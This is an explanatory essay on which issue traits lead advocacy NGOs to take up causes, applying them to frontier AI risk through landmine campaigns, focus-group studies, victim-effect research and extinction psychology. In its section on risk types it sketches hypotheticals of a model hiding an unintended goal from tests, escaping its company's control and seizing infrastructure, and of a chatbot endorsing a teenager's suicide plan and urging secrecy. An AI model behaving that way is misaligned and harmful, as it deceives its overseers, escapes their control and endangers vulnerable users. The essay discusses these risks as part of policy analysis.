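# Frontier AI risk and the issue traits that advocacy NGOs favor

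## The traits campaigners look for and the AI risk they are tested on

Advocacy NGOs are non-governmental organizations that campaign to change law, policy or corporate conduct. Two of the best known, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, document abuses, publish reports, lobby governments and international bodies, and try to shame offenders into changing course. Political scientists have long asked why some problems become international causes while others, sometimes affecting far more people, do not. One influential answer is that the traits of the problem itself matter, and that campaigners do best when people the public sees as vulnerable suffer bodily harm and it is easy to say who caused the harm and how.

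Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is a hard issue for advocacy NGOs to campaign on. The risk comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the worst outcomes researchers fear have not happened. If NGOs do favor the traits described here, established ones are likely to be slow to take the issue up. Campaigners who want to change that might do better to start with injuries AI systems already cause.

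### What advocacy NGOs do and why they turn causes away

Advocates have adopted many new methods since the 1990s. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, describe environmental groups that use satellite data and drones to watch for deforestation and illegal fishing. Other advocates work quietly with the independent experts on United Nations human rights bodies to influence how those experts interpret the law. More than twenty permanent digital organizations, such as MoveOn in the United States, test campaign messages on their members and then mobilize those members to press national politicians.

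Even so, NGOs remain short of money and staff. Hall and colleagues note that 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding. They also describe how NGOs have become more like businesses to secure funds, spending more staff time on administration and tending to moderate their demands.

An NGO therefore turns down most of the causes people bring to it. In *New human rights issues*, the political scientist Clifford Bob (2009) gives the example of South Asia's Dalits, once called Untouchables, whom the major human rights organizations long neglected. They number about 160 million in India and another 90 million elsewhere. Bob also quotes a 2001 statement in which Human Rights Watch said there were many serious violations that it "simply lacks the capacity to address". The organization said its choices also depended on the severity of the violations, access to the country, the availability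 of information, how far outside pressure could move the abusers, and the need for balance across political divides.

Bob adds that a cause has to fit the organization. Amnesty International campaigned against female genital mutilation only after long internal questioning, because its earlier work had centered on other kinds of rights. Staff who deal directly with victims may want to take on a new cause, but managers usually decide, and they have an interest in keeping the organization on its existing course.

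Bob calls the leading human rights NGOs gatekeepers, meaning central, well-connected organizations whose adoption of an issue leads others to adopt it. Journalists, officials and smaller groups treat a gatekeeper's choice as a sign that the issue deserves attention. For instance, campaigners had raised the alarm about autonomous weapons since 2004, but other NGOs virtually ignored them until Human Rights Watch published on the subject in 2012, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*.

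### From Keck and Sikkink's claim to four traits

The best-known account of which causes succeed comes from the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) they argued that campaigns across borders work best on two kinds of issue:

- bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short causal chain assigns responsibility for it;
- legal equality of opportunity, as when a law denies one group the standing that others have.

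They reason that a cross-border campaign has to persuade people from different cultures and political systems. Cultures interpret bodily harm differently, but in most of them it offends some basic idea of human dignity.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use the claim to explain the outcomes of some older campaigns. Many of the same people organized against slavery, for women's suffrage and against alcohol. The slavery and suffrage campaigns succeeded internationally, but the temperance campaign never won over enough countries, though it was also powerful. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the claim might also explain why norms against smoking and drinking suddenly grew stronger once the public learned that secondhand smoke harmed bystanders and that drinking during pregnancy harmed babies. These examples are suggestive, but they are a weak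 test because the explanation came after the outcomes were known.

People who run campaigns have arrived at similar lists. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, wrote in a 2004 essay (excerpted in Open Casebook's *Unit Six*) that shaming a government requires clarity about the violation, the violator and the remedy. If any of these is missing, an organization's power to shame is "greatly diminished". The political scientist Charli Carpenter later asked what makes gatekeepers take up an issue. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter's list includes an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clear problem with a credible solution, and emotional appeal. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reports that such traits were only one of five sets of factors in focus groups with practitioners.

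Together, these accounts describe four issue traits: bodily harm to identifiable vulnerable people, a short causal chain, a clear culprit, and an existing legal frame.

Keck and Sikkink treated the causal chain and the culprit as one trait, but there is good reason to separate them. In the campaign against infant male circumcision, which Carpenter studied, the act leads directly to the alleged injury. But the culprits would have been the children's own parents, and the campaign never made a convincing case against them. Amnesty International also lacked medical proof that the procedure was harmful. Roth gives the example of a failing public health system. A corrupt government or stingy foreign donors may be to blame, and the usual answer is "all of the above", which makes it hard to stigmatize anyone.

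The legal frame covers any law, treaty or settled norm that lets campaigners call the conduct a violation, so it is much broader than Keck and Sikkink's category of legal equality. Finnemore and Sikkink call the fit between a new claim and norms that people already accept "adjacency". They cite Richard Price, a scholar of weapons bans, who found that the prohibition on chemical weapons drew strength from an older prohibition on poison, which had nothing to do with equality of opportunity. An AI catastrophe that killed people whatever their legal status would fail a test of legal equality almost by definition, but it might still fit the broader legal frame.

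The four traits leave out the remedy, which both Roth and Carpenter include. A campaign could therefore have all four traits and still stall because nobody agrees on what to do.

Scholars also disagree about whether traits belong to an issue at all. Price argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, so their horror cannot explain why they alone attracted such a prohibition. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that campaigners have to build the link between an old norm and a new one. Roth's essay gives an example. When a poor country fails to school all its children, the problem looks like a shortage of money, on which an outside NGO has little authority. Human Rights Watch was considering a project on school fees instead. Fees foreseeably shut out the children of poor families, so it could attack them as discriminatory. Such reframing presents the same problem through a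 different harm, victim, cause or law. A low score on a trait may therefore reflect how campaigners have presented an issue so far, and a better presentation may raise it.

### Four test questions, with landmines as the example

Each trait translates into a question with three possible answers.

| Trait | Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm to identifiable vulnerable people | Can campaigners point to people whom the problem has killed or injured, and whom the public sees as vulnerable? | Many such victims, with names and faces | Real injuries, but the victims are few, statistical or unsympathetic | No victims yet, or no bodily injury |
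| Short causal chain | Can a layperson follow the path from act to injury in a sentence or two? | One or two steps that hardly anyone disputes | Several steps, or one that the parties dispute | Many steps, and experts disagree about whether they lead to the harm |
| Clear culprit | Is some person, company or government mainly responsible, and able to act otherwise? | One party, or a few of the same kind | Several parties share the blame, or the main one has a respectable defense | Blame spreads so widely that no target stands out |
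| Existing legal frame | Does a rule already in force condemn the conduct? | A rule plainly covers it | A general rule covers it by analogy, or only in some places | Campaigners must ask for a wholly new rule |

Anti-personnel landmines are the standard example of an issue with the traits campaigners look for, and the campaign against them led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997.

Landmines cause bodily harm, one of the traits campaigners look for. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the landmine campaign's own annual survey. Civilians made up 90% of the casualties, and almost half of those civilians were children. In Afghanistan, children made up 77% of all casualties (UN News, 2025). Price found that campaigners in the 1990s relied on graphic images of such injuries to mobilize support.

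Landmines have the short causal chain that campaigners look for. Someone lays a mine, and someone else steps on it. Decades may pass between the two events, but no expert has to explain the connection.

Landmines have a **clear culprit**, with one reservation. Where a known army is laying mines, campaigners can name it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) blames Russian forces for using them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022 and for thousands of casualties there. But in an old minefield, nobody may know who laid the mine that went off. The campaign therefore addressed every government that made, stored or used mines, since each could stop.

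**The campaign to ban landmines had an existing legal frame.** Before 1997, the laws of war already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, which a buried mine cannot do. A 1980 convention on conventional weapons also restricted how armies could use mines. The demand for a total ban was new, but it extended rules that most governments had already accepted.

Finnemore and Sikkink cite how quickly governments accepted the ban as support for the claim about bodily harm. Price's study of the landmine campaign fits the claim, but his study of the taboo on chemical weapons does not.

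### Loss of control, catastrophic misuse and present harms

"AI risk" covers problems that would score very differently on these questions, so loss of control, catastrophic misuse and present harms need separate treatment. The first two make up the catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and present harms are the obvious alternative subject for a campaign.

**Loss of control** is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. Suppose a company uses thousands of copies of a model to run its research. Training has left the model with a goal the engineers did not intend, and their tests don't reveal it. The copies spread to computers outside the company and gain control of money and infrastructure. People try to shut them down too late, and a great many people die.

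**Catastrophic misuse** is a mass-casualty attack that people carry out with the help of AI. Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic but lacks the training. Its members use a model to learn how to grow and alter a virus and to correct their mistakes. They release the virus in an airport, and it kills people in dozens of countries.

**Present harms** are injuries that AI systems are already causing people. Suppose a fifteen-year-old confides in a chatbot every night for months. When the teenager writes about a plan for suicide, the chatbot's replies go along with it and advise against telling anyone. The teenager dies, and the parents find the conversation on the phone.

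The scenarios differ in scale, in whether anyone intends the harm, and in whether there are already victims. Catastrophic misuse gives campaigners a villain because somebody intends the deaths, though that villain may not be the company they want to regulate. Nobody intends the deaths in a loss-of-control scenario. Present harms already have victims, but they need not involve frontier AI. An old, simple face-recognition system, for example, can lead police to arrest the wrong person. A rule that addresses such a harm may not affect the most capable models.

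### Adoption, public attention and government action

Claims about what makes a campaign "work" often run together outcomes that can come apart:

- **Issue adoption.** An established NGO decides to campaign on a problem, with staff and money, beyond signing a statement.
- **The public agenda.** The press covers the problem, voters hold views on it, and politicians feel they must respond.
- **Government action.** A legislature passes a law or states agree on a treaty, and officials then enforce it.

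Bob distinguishes between adoption by gatekeepers, the decision of states, and implementation at home. Adoption usually brings publicity and resources. Bob warns that real cases seldom follow a neat sequence. NGOs or states sometimes start the process and look for victims afterwards, and public attention can also come first. Carpenter allows that a sudden public event, which she calls a trigger event, can open room for a waiting issue and put it on the agenda even when it lacks the usual attributes. The reviewer for E-International Relations complains that the book gives no examples of this. Once governments become involved, organized opponents do too, as Bob shows with the coalitions that formed against the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

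Keck and Sikkink made a claim about which campaigns are effective, whereas Carpenter's list concerns which issues gatekeepers adopt. The two are connected, since an NGO with limited staff will prefer a campaign it expects to win. But evidence that a trait attracts NGOs does not show that it persuades governments to act, and a government may regulate a problem that no major NGO has campaigned on.

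Syria and Myanmar, which have never joined the landmine treaty, recorded the most casualties in 2025, with more than 1,500 and more than 700 respectively, according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026). Some members of the treaty also backed away from it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to withdraw in 2025, as Common Dreams (2025) reported, and Ukraine announced that it would suspend its obligations until the end of its war with Russia, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. At least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals. The NGOs were still campaigning, and landmines scored as high on all four traits as they had in 1997, but these governments now felt more threatened by Russia.

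## How well issue traits predict what NGOs take up

Which issues NGOs adopt is a fairer test of the traits than which treaties governments support. An established NGO largely chooses its own issues, whereas governments decide on treaties for reasons that NGOs cannot control, such as a threat from Russia. Political scientists have asked senior NGO staff how they choose issues, compared adopted issues with neglected ones, and traced how particular campaigns began. They find that the traits matter, but an NGO's existing work, partners and staff can matter as much or more.

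### What senior officials said about choosing issues

The most direct evidence comes from *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, by Charli Carpenter, Sirin Duygulu, Alexander Montgomery and Anna Rapp. They studied the "human security network", a loose community of organizations that try to protect people, rather than states, from war, repression and deprivation.

The team first mapped the network by surveying practitioners and tracing the hyperlinks between organizations' websites, since a group tends to link to organizations it works with or respects. An organization that many others link to is near the center of the network, and its choices are likely to influence theirs.

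In 2009 the team held six focus groups with 43 senior officials from 39 organizations. The officials first discussed in general why some issues get attention and others do not, and then discussed specific issues that the network had neglected, including autonomous weapons. The second part is more useful because people who describe their profession in general terms may leave out what sways them in a real case.

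The researchers sorted the comments into five kinds of explanation. Two concerned the people promoting an issue and the organization that might adopt it. The other three changed noticeably between the two parts of the discussion.

| Explanation | Share of comments, general discussion | Share of comments, specific issues |
|---|---|---|
| Traits of the issue | 16% | 33% |
| Relations within the network | 14% | 21% |
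| Wider political context | 45% | 27% |

When officials spoke in general terms, they mostly talked about politics. When they discussed a real issue, they talked about the issue itself twice as much. Carpenter later wrote that practitioners "pay lip-service" to a range of factors, but that factors within the network are especially important.

The officials said it helps if the victims are clearly vulnerable and someone is clearly guilty of harming them. They were wary of complex issues and preferred problems they could measure. The first three preferences closely match the traits of vulnerable victims, a clear culprit and a short causal chain, while measurability is an additional trait. An NGO that can count casualties can show donors that a problem is large, and later that it is shrinking. It cannot do this for a catastrophe that has not happened, because there are no casualties to count.

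These results partly support the idea that the traits predict which issues NGOs take up. Issue traits were the largest of the three categories in the second part of the study, but they made up only 33% of the comments. The category also includes traits other than the four tested here, so less than 33% of the officials' comments were about those four.

The percentages are also rough, because the coders' agreement averaged only 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Random coding mistakes usually make differences look smaller, so they probably don't explain why the share for issue traits doubled. A bigger worry is that some remarks could fit more than one category. An official who says an issue "isn't really ours" could be talking about the issue, the organization or the network.

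What NGO officials say in a focus group also does not determine which issues their organizations adopt. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross at first dismissed autonomous weapons as "too science-fiction" (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen 2019, *Targeting Lethal Weapons*). Within a few years, Human Rights Watch was helping to lead the campaign against them, although the weapons still had no victims.

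### How relations between organizations shape the traits

Carpenter and her co-authors argue that relations within the network help determine how officials perceive an issue's traits, rather than acting as a separate influence. Officials considered whether an issue linked to their existing work, whose turf it was, and which other organizations had signed on.

The campaign against infant male circumcision scored weakly on bodily harm partly because of the medical evidence and partly because of what other organizations were already saying and doing. According to E-International Relations, the World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS program were promoting male circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV. Campaigners therefore had to describe as an injury something that two central organizations recommended as a health measure. They also had to compete with the campaign against female genital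 mutilation, a practice that most people in the network considered far graver.

According to Carpenter's book, a new issue should fall in the narrow range where it differs enough from the network's existing issues to justify separate work, but not so much that it clashes with them.

Advocacy organizations can neglect a cause with sympathetic victims because of how they divide responsibility for issues. For *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), Carpenter ran focus groups with humanitarian practitioners about the stigma faced by children born of wartime rape, a subject that had received little attention from advocates. Carpenter concluded that the conditions for adoption arise mainly from dynamics across issue networks, rather than within any one of them. In a later post, *Where is the Global Attention to Children Born of War?*, Carpenter wrote that organizations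 in one sector left these children to the child protection agencies, and "the babies fall through the cracks".

This case is consistent with the claim about traits, because stigma is not in itself a bodily injury and blame for it spreads across families and communities. But it also shows that vulnerable victims are not enough for NGOs to take up an issue when each sector considers those victims another sector's responsibility. Frontier AI could fall into a similar gap if human rights groups leave AI-assisted pandemics to health or disarmament groups, and those groups leave AI models to digital rights organizations.

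The organization that takes up an issue also influences which traits the public sees. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe how NGOs divided over small arms in the late 1990s. Amnesty International stressed the weapons' indiscriminate effects on civilians. Oxfam treated small arms as a problem of development and governance, and other groups preferred to talk about preventing conflict. All of these descriptions involve people injured by guns, but the victims, the culprits and the relevant law differ.

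### Matching a cause to an NGO's agenda and methods

Clifford Bob describes a market in which groups that want help compete for the support of a few powerful NGOs, and NGOs respond to demand from donors and political audiences. A group with a grievance therefore has good reason to stress the parts of its situation that match an NGO's agenda and play down the rest.

If Bob is right, researchers who study a cause after an NGO has adopted it will tend to find the favored traits, because the people who pitched the cause have already emphasized them. In the case of landmines, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that the campaign developed its distinct humanitarian message after the Red Cross endorsed a ban in February 1994, more than a year after the campaign began. It then used pictures of the injured and annual figures on victims, amputees and lost farmland. Mines had been maiming people for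 decades, but the campaign helped make the victims identifiable and countable, which are the traits that make landmines look like an ideal issue today.

An NGO's working methods also influence which issues it takes up. For *Prioritization in Human Rights NGOs*, Krause (2019) used 40 interviews from 2013 to 2017 with program staff at 19 Western human rights organizations. She found that these organizations divide resources among country and thematic teams, and among accepted kinds of work such as reports and campaigns, rather than allocating them directly to issues. If a problem belongs to no team, nobody argues for its share of the budget.

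Krause also gives a practical reason why NGOs prefer identifiable victims. Human rights researchers look for individual victims to interview, then check each account against other sources. Superiors had held back research by several of her respondents because the information was not good enough or too few people directly affected had testified. An NGO that works this way will struggle to take up any harm that has no witnesses yet, however serious its staff think the danger is.

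That obstacle is easier to remove than a lack of public sympathy, because an organization can hire people with different skills or accept technical evaluations and company documents as evidence. Krause's interviews suggest that an NGO may turn down a problem because it doesn't suit the way the organization produces evidence, but she acknowledges that the interviews cannot show how much these routines matter compared with the issues themselves.

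### The trouble with studying successful campaigns

Most case studies behind the claim that issue traits predict what NGOs take up examine successful campaigns, which creates selection bias. To test whether a trait predicts adoption, researchers also have to look at neglected causes. For example, if nine out of ten adopted causes involved bodily harm to vulnerable people, and nine out of ten neglected causes did too, that trait would not help predict which causes NGOs adopt.

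In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) observed that since the early 1990s campaigners had ignored at least as many weapons systems as they had helped to ban. She compared two weapons that already had norms against them, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that campaigners were not seriously considering at the time, depleted uranium munitions and autonomous weapons.

Bodily harm to existing victims does not separate the two pairs:

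| | Norm in place by 2011 | No serious campaign for a norm by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **People already harmed, or said to be** | Landmines | Depleted uranium munitions |
| **Weapon still emerging** | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |

Campaigners acted against blinding lasers while the technology was still emerging, but they did not make the same effort against depleted uranium, which critics said had harmed the health of thousands of people in conflict zones.

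A defender of the traits could reply that the short causal chain accounts for both weapons, since it is easy to explain how a laser blinds a soldier but hard to show that uranium dust caused a particular illness. This is reasonable, but it turns to one trait after another has failed to predict the outcome. With four traits to choose from, someone who already knows the outcome can nearly always find one that fits. To avoid this, researchers would have to score issues before they know which ones NGOs will adopt.

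Carpenter attributes the outcomes to the different choices that highly connected organizations made about the four weapons. This helps to explain why smaller groups followed, but not why the highly connected organizations took up one weapon issue rather than another. Issue traits could still have influenced those choices.

Explosive weapons in towns and cities are harder to explain by the traits, because they score well on all four. Shelling and bombing kill civilians, including children. The causal chain from explosion to injury is short, and investigators can often identify the army responsible. The laws of war apply here as they did to landmines. Yet in 2009 Carpenter found that the issue had no salience among humanitarian disarmament groups, even after the many civilian casualties of the 2003 war in Iraq. NGOs had documented such attacks for years but had no joint campaign against the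 practice.

NGOs started a campaign against explosive weapons in March 2011. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute it largely to two experienced campaigners, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash. Moyes had written about explosive weapons while working for one NGO, but found little interest there. He left and founded an organization called Article 36 with Nash, whom he knew from the campaign against cluster munitions. They used their contacts from earlier campaigns to build support. Explosive weapons had the same traits in 2011 as in 2009, but by 2011 two well-connected people were free to work on them.

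### Staff, timing and trigger events

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied six disarmament campaigns, which targeted landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons and autonomous weapons. They mapped the links between the campaigns' websites, interviewed participants and followed the careers of staff. They found that the same organizations and people kept reappearing. When one campaign wound down, its members looked for a new target that would let them use their existing skills and relationships.

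Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also dispute how much power gatekeepers have. The Red Cross, a leading authority on landmines, first favored technical limits rather than a ban. Human Rights Watch initially opposed a ban on cluster munitions and asked for a moratorium on their production and sale, partly because many countries were not properly implementing existing law. Both organizations later joined calls for a ban that others had already made. They suggest that large NGOs sometimes join because they fear losing influence over how a campaign presents the issue.

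The study's evidence is stronger on when campaigns start than on which issues NGOs choose. It covers the six most prominent campaigns of the previous 25 years, all on issues that NGOs had already taken up. It therefore cannot show how many other targets the same people rejected, or whether weak traits were the reason. Available staff and familiar partners may explain why a campaign started in 2003 rather than 1999, even if the traits helped decide which weapons were on the shortlist.

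The study also helps to assess the role of trigger events, such as wars, massacres or accidents. The usual view is that these events make an issue prominent and advocates use the attention. Carpenter goes further, suggesting that an event can also make up for traits the issue lacks.

The disarmament campaigns do not follow the usual pattern well:

- **Small arms.** Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch highlighted the role of small arms in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Other groups were busy with landmines, and a wider network formed only in 1998, after governments had agreed on the landmine treaty.
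- **Cluster munitions.** NGOs documented the harm these weapons did in Kosovo in 1998–99, but did not form their coalition until 2003. A later war in Lebanon, in which Israel used cluster bombs, gave the existing campaign a focal point.
- **Autonomous weapons.** No obvious trigger event came before the campaign.

An event is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. It seems to help most when a coalition already exists and has people available to respond. But these cases provide little evidence either way on Carpenter's bolder suggestion that an event could make up for missing traits, because small arms and cluster munitions already had large numbers of victims before the wars. It is unclear whether an AI disaster short of catastrophe could make up for the traits frontier AI lacks.

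### What quantitative studies add

A good quantitative test would start with a list of the causes that people had brought to major NGOs over several years. Researchers would score each cause on the four traits without knowing whether NGOs had taken it up, then check which causes received staff and money. They would also have to record each NGO's existing work and partners, to separate the effect of the traits from the effect of a cause's fit with that NGO. Carpenter's focus groups and the study of six campaigns each cover part of this. The statistical work on NGOs mostly concerns decisions other than which causes to take up.

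Hadden and Jasny (2017), in *The power of peers*, modeled the tactics of climate change NGOs and found that an NGO was more likely to adopt protest tactics when organizations directly connected to it did so. This supports the view that NGOs take cues from one another. But the finding concerns how NGOs campaign on an issue they have already chosen, and an NGO can copy a protest more easily than it can open a new program.

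*Why do civil society organizations campaign to influence intergovernmental organizations?* (Forster and Heinzel, 2024) reports an experiment. Forster and Heinzel worked with the Bretton Woods Project, an NGO that monitors the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, to write an open letter calling for a fairer way to choose the head of the IMF. In March 2024 they emailed 8,226 civil society organizations registered with the United Nations. One group received a plain description of the campaign. The others also read that signing would make their organization more visible, that the current system was unequal, or that the letter was a chance to influence the choice.

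483 organizations (5.9%) signed. None of the three appeals produced a higher rate than the plain description, and the appeal to political influence produced a significantly lower one. Organizations apparently differ in what motivates them, so one argument may attract some and leave others indifferent.

The experiment varied the pitch and kept the issue the same, so it cannot show whether bodily harm or a clear culprit would have drawn more signatures. It does show that hundreds of organizations will sign a demand that involves no bodily injury, but signing did not commit them to further work. Signatures on a statement such as the September 2026 call for a frontier AI moratorium are therefore weak evidence that the signers have adopted the issue.

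More recent research has not closed the gap. Hall and colleagues' 2025 agenda for the field gave priority to government restrictions on NGOs, tensions inside advocacy networks and how countries put international norms into practice. They still listed who sets a network's agenda among the questions that networks struggle over.

### A tendency, not a requirement

The evidence supports using the traits to estimate whether an NGO will find an issue easy or hard to take up. Senior officials cite them when judging real proposals, and the methods of human rights research give NGOs a practical reason to prefer harms with living witnesses. Other things being equal, NGOs are probably more likely to take up a cause with several of the traits. Nobody has measured how much more likely, so adding up the scores would suggest false precision.

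Low scores for frontier AI would be a reason to expect established NGOs to move slowly and raise predictable objections. NGOs could still take up the issue, since they have campaigned against weapons that had not yet hurt anyone. A forecast should also consider whether AI connects to an NGO's current work, whether one of its teams would take responsibility for the issue, and whether experienced campaigners are looking for their next issue. Advocates can influence some of these factors without changing how the public sees the risk, for example by bringing a proposal to an NGO as one of its large campaigns is ending.

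## Bodily harm to identifiable, vulnerable people

Neither loss of control nor catastrophic misuse has killed anyone yet, so campaigners against these risks have no victims to point to. How much this hurts them depends on how victims help campaigns. Psychologists have mostly studied whether naming a victim increases donations, and the evidence that it does has weakened considerably. Victims also help campaigns in ways that depend less on donors' sympathy.

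### What a victim does for a campaign

The parents in the chatbot scenario, who find the conversation on their child's phone, can give testimony. An NGO researcher can interview them, read the messages and check the dates with the school or the police. The organization then has a documented case to publish, which is the kind of evidence Krause found human rights groups rely on.

The parents also give journalists a story, with a date, a photograph and people to quote. One picture can attract attention that years of casualty figures have not. The war in Syria had lasted more than four years when newspapers printed photographs in September 2015 of Alan Kurdi, a small refugee boy who had drowned. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" surged that month, according to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *One Picture Broke the Heart of the World* (2016).

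Coverage of a single victim can bring in money. The public gave more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987, and £275,000 for the medical care of Ali Abbas, a boy wounded in the Iraq war (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006, *Sympathy and callousness*).

Victims and their families have a moral standing that professional campaigners lack. A legislator can dismiss a lobbyist as self-interested or an expert as speculative, but will find it harder to dismiss a bereaved parent. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter.

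Finally, the parents can sue, as some families have done over chatbots and suicide. US federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, which someone worried about a future catastrophe will struggle to do. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may help a campaign even if the case never reaches a verdict.

Whether the public sees the victims as vulnerable also matters. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided whether to subsidize drugs for patients with AIDS. When a second task kept them from thinking carefully, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for their own infection. People are unlikely to react that way to a child, but they might to an adult who ignored a chatbot's warnings.

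### Do people give more to a named victim?

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a specific person more readily than anonymous or statistical victims. Small and colleagues tested it in four experiments around a university in Pennsylvania. Each participant earned five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave figures on hunger in Africa, including that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. The other had a picture of a girl, Rokia, and described her as a seven-year-old from Mali who faced severe hunger.

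In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants first read a short note explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among those who didn't read the note, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and people who read the figures gave $1.17. Among those who did, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The note reduced donations to Rokia and barely changed donations to the statistical victims.

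Another of the experiments, with 159 people, tested combining a personal story with statistics. Rokia's story alone raised $2.38, the figures alone raised $1.14, and a letter containing both raised $1.43. If this held generally, a campaign that told the story of one teenager's suicide and then warned of a billion deaths might weaken its own appeal.

The original findings already called for caution. Each version of the first experiment had only about 30 readers. Small and colleagues attributed the effect to sympathy, but people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures, although their feelings were more closely correlated with how much they donated.

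Later evidence is much less favorable. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a very weak average correlation, 0.05, between identifying a victim and helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly for a single victim, and in requests for money that showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need, which describes Rokia's case almost exactly.

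Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the studies that Lee and Feeley had collected. They found signs of publication bias, with positive results more likely to be published. After they corrected for it, the average correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated the study by Small and colleagues and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this attempt as the only replication of the original study and as failed.

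| Evidence | Share of the variation in helping that identifying the victim explains |
|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, first experiment | About 6% |
| Lee and Feeley, average of 41 results | About 0.25% |
| Maier and colleagues, same results corrected for publication bias | Almost none |
| Maier and colleagues, new experiment | None, and probably no more than 0.3% |

A second well-known experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, found that people gave most to a single sick child with a name and a face. When researchers repeated it with 1,835 Americans, participants gave about as much to one child as to eight, and naming the children made no difference. The replication was limited because the donations were imaginary and capped at $5, and many participants chose the maximum. However, *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that a review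 led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam found the effect had also failed in field experiments with real donations.

A review of 21 earlier reviews placed focusing on individuals among the best-supported ways to raise donations. However, Bekkers and colleagues warn that reviews built only on published studies are likely to overstate effects, and Maier and colleagues found such overstatement here. On present evidence, naming a victim probably adds little or nothing to the average donation, though it may help a little in appeals that resemble Rokia's.

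The photographs of Baby Jessica and Alan Kurdi caused a sensation, but they are weak evidence of what an average photograph of a suffering child achieves. Charities publish such photographs all the time, and the public forgets nearly all of them.

The newer findings are more encouraging for AI campaigners than the older research because they weaken the case that people cannot care about unnamed victims. But the experiments tested only small gifts from strangers. NGOs still need someone to interview, reporters need a story, and courts need a plaintiff.

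Large numbers of victims may not make up for the lack of an identifiable one, either. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, supports "compassion fade", the tendency to offer less help to a large group than to one person with the same needs. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic calls the public's failure to respond to mass killing "psychic numbing". The replication with 1,835 Americans found no compassion fade, but it also did not find that eight children drew more help than one. Campaigns therefore can't count on a forecast of a billion deaths moving people a thousand times as much as a forecast of a million.

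### How people judge extinction

Loss of control could kill everyone, and many of the people who work to prevent it consider extinction far worse than any catastrophe that leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this view by comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two because extinction would also end humanity's future, though he expected most people to disagree.

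In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

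Only 23% of the British participants chose the step from 80% to 100%. To find out why, the researchers gave other groups altered versions of the question, and then repeated the study in the United States.

| Version of the question | UK: share who found the last 20% worse | US: share who found the last 20% worse |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
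| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very good, long future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences. More people thought about the loss of the species when the victims were zebras, or when humans were sterilized instead of killed. The sterilization result was weaker in the United States, where the difference from the basic version was not statistically significant.

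The question may encourage people to simply compare 80 with 20. In a separate American sample, 78% called extinction bad, and participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, so the results do not mean that people are indifferent to extinction. As with other disasters, they apparently object to it mainly because a great many people would die.

Campaigners who rely on their own reactions are likely to misjudge this. Schubert and colleagues also asked the basic question of people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found the last 20% worse. Similarly, *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found compassion fade only among people who were not environmentalists.

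The same team found a similar pattern among Oxford students, 37% of whom chose the step to extinction, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares one author with the earlier study and did not compare extinction with near-extinction. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad.

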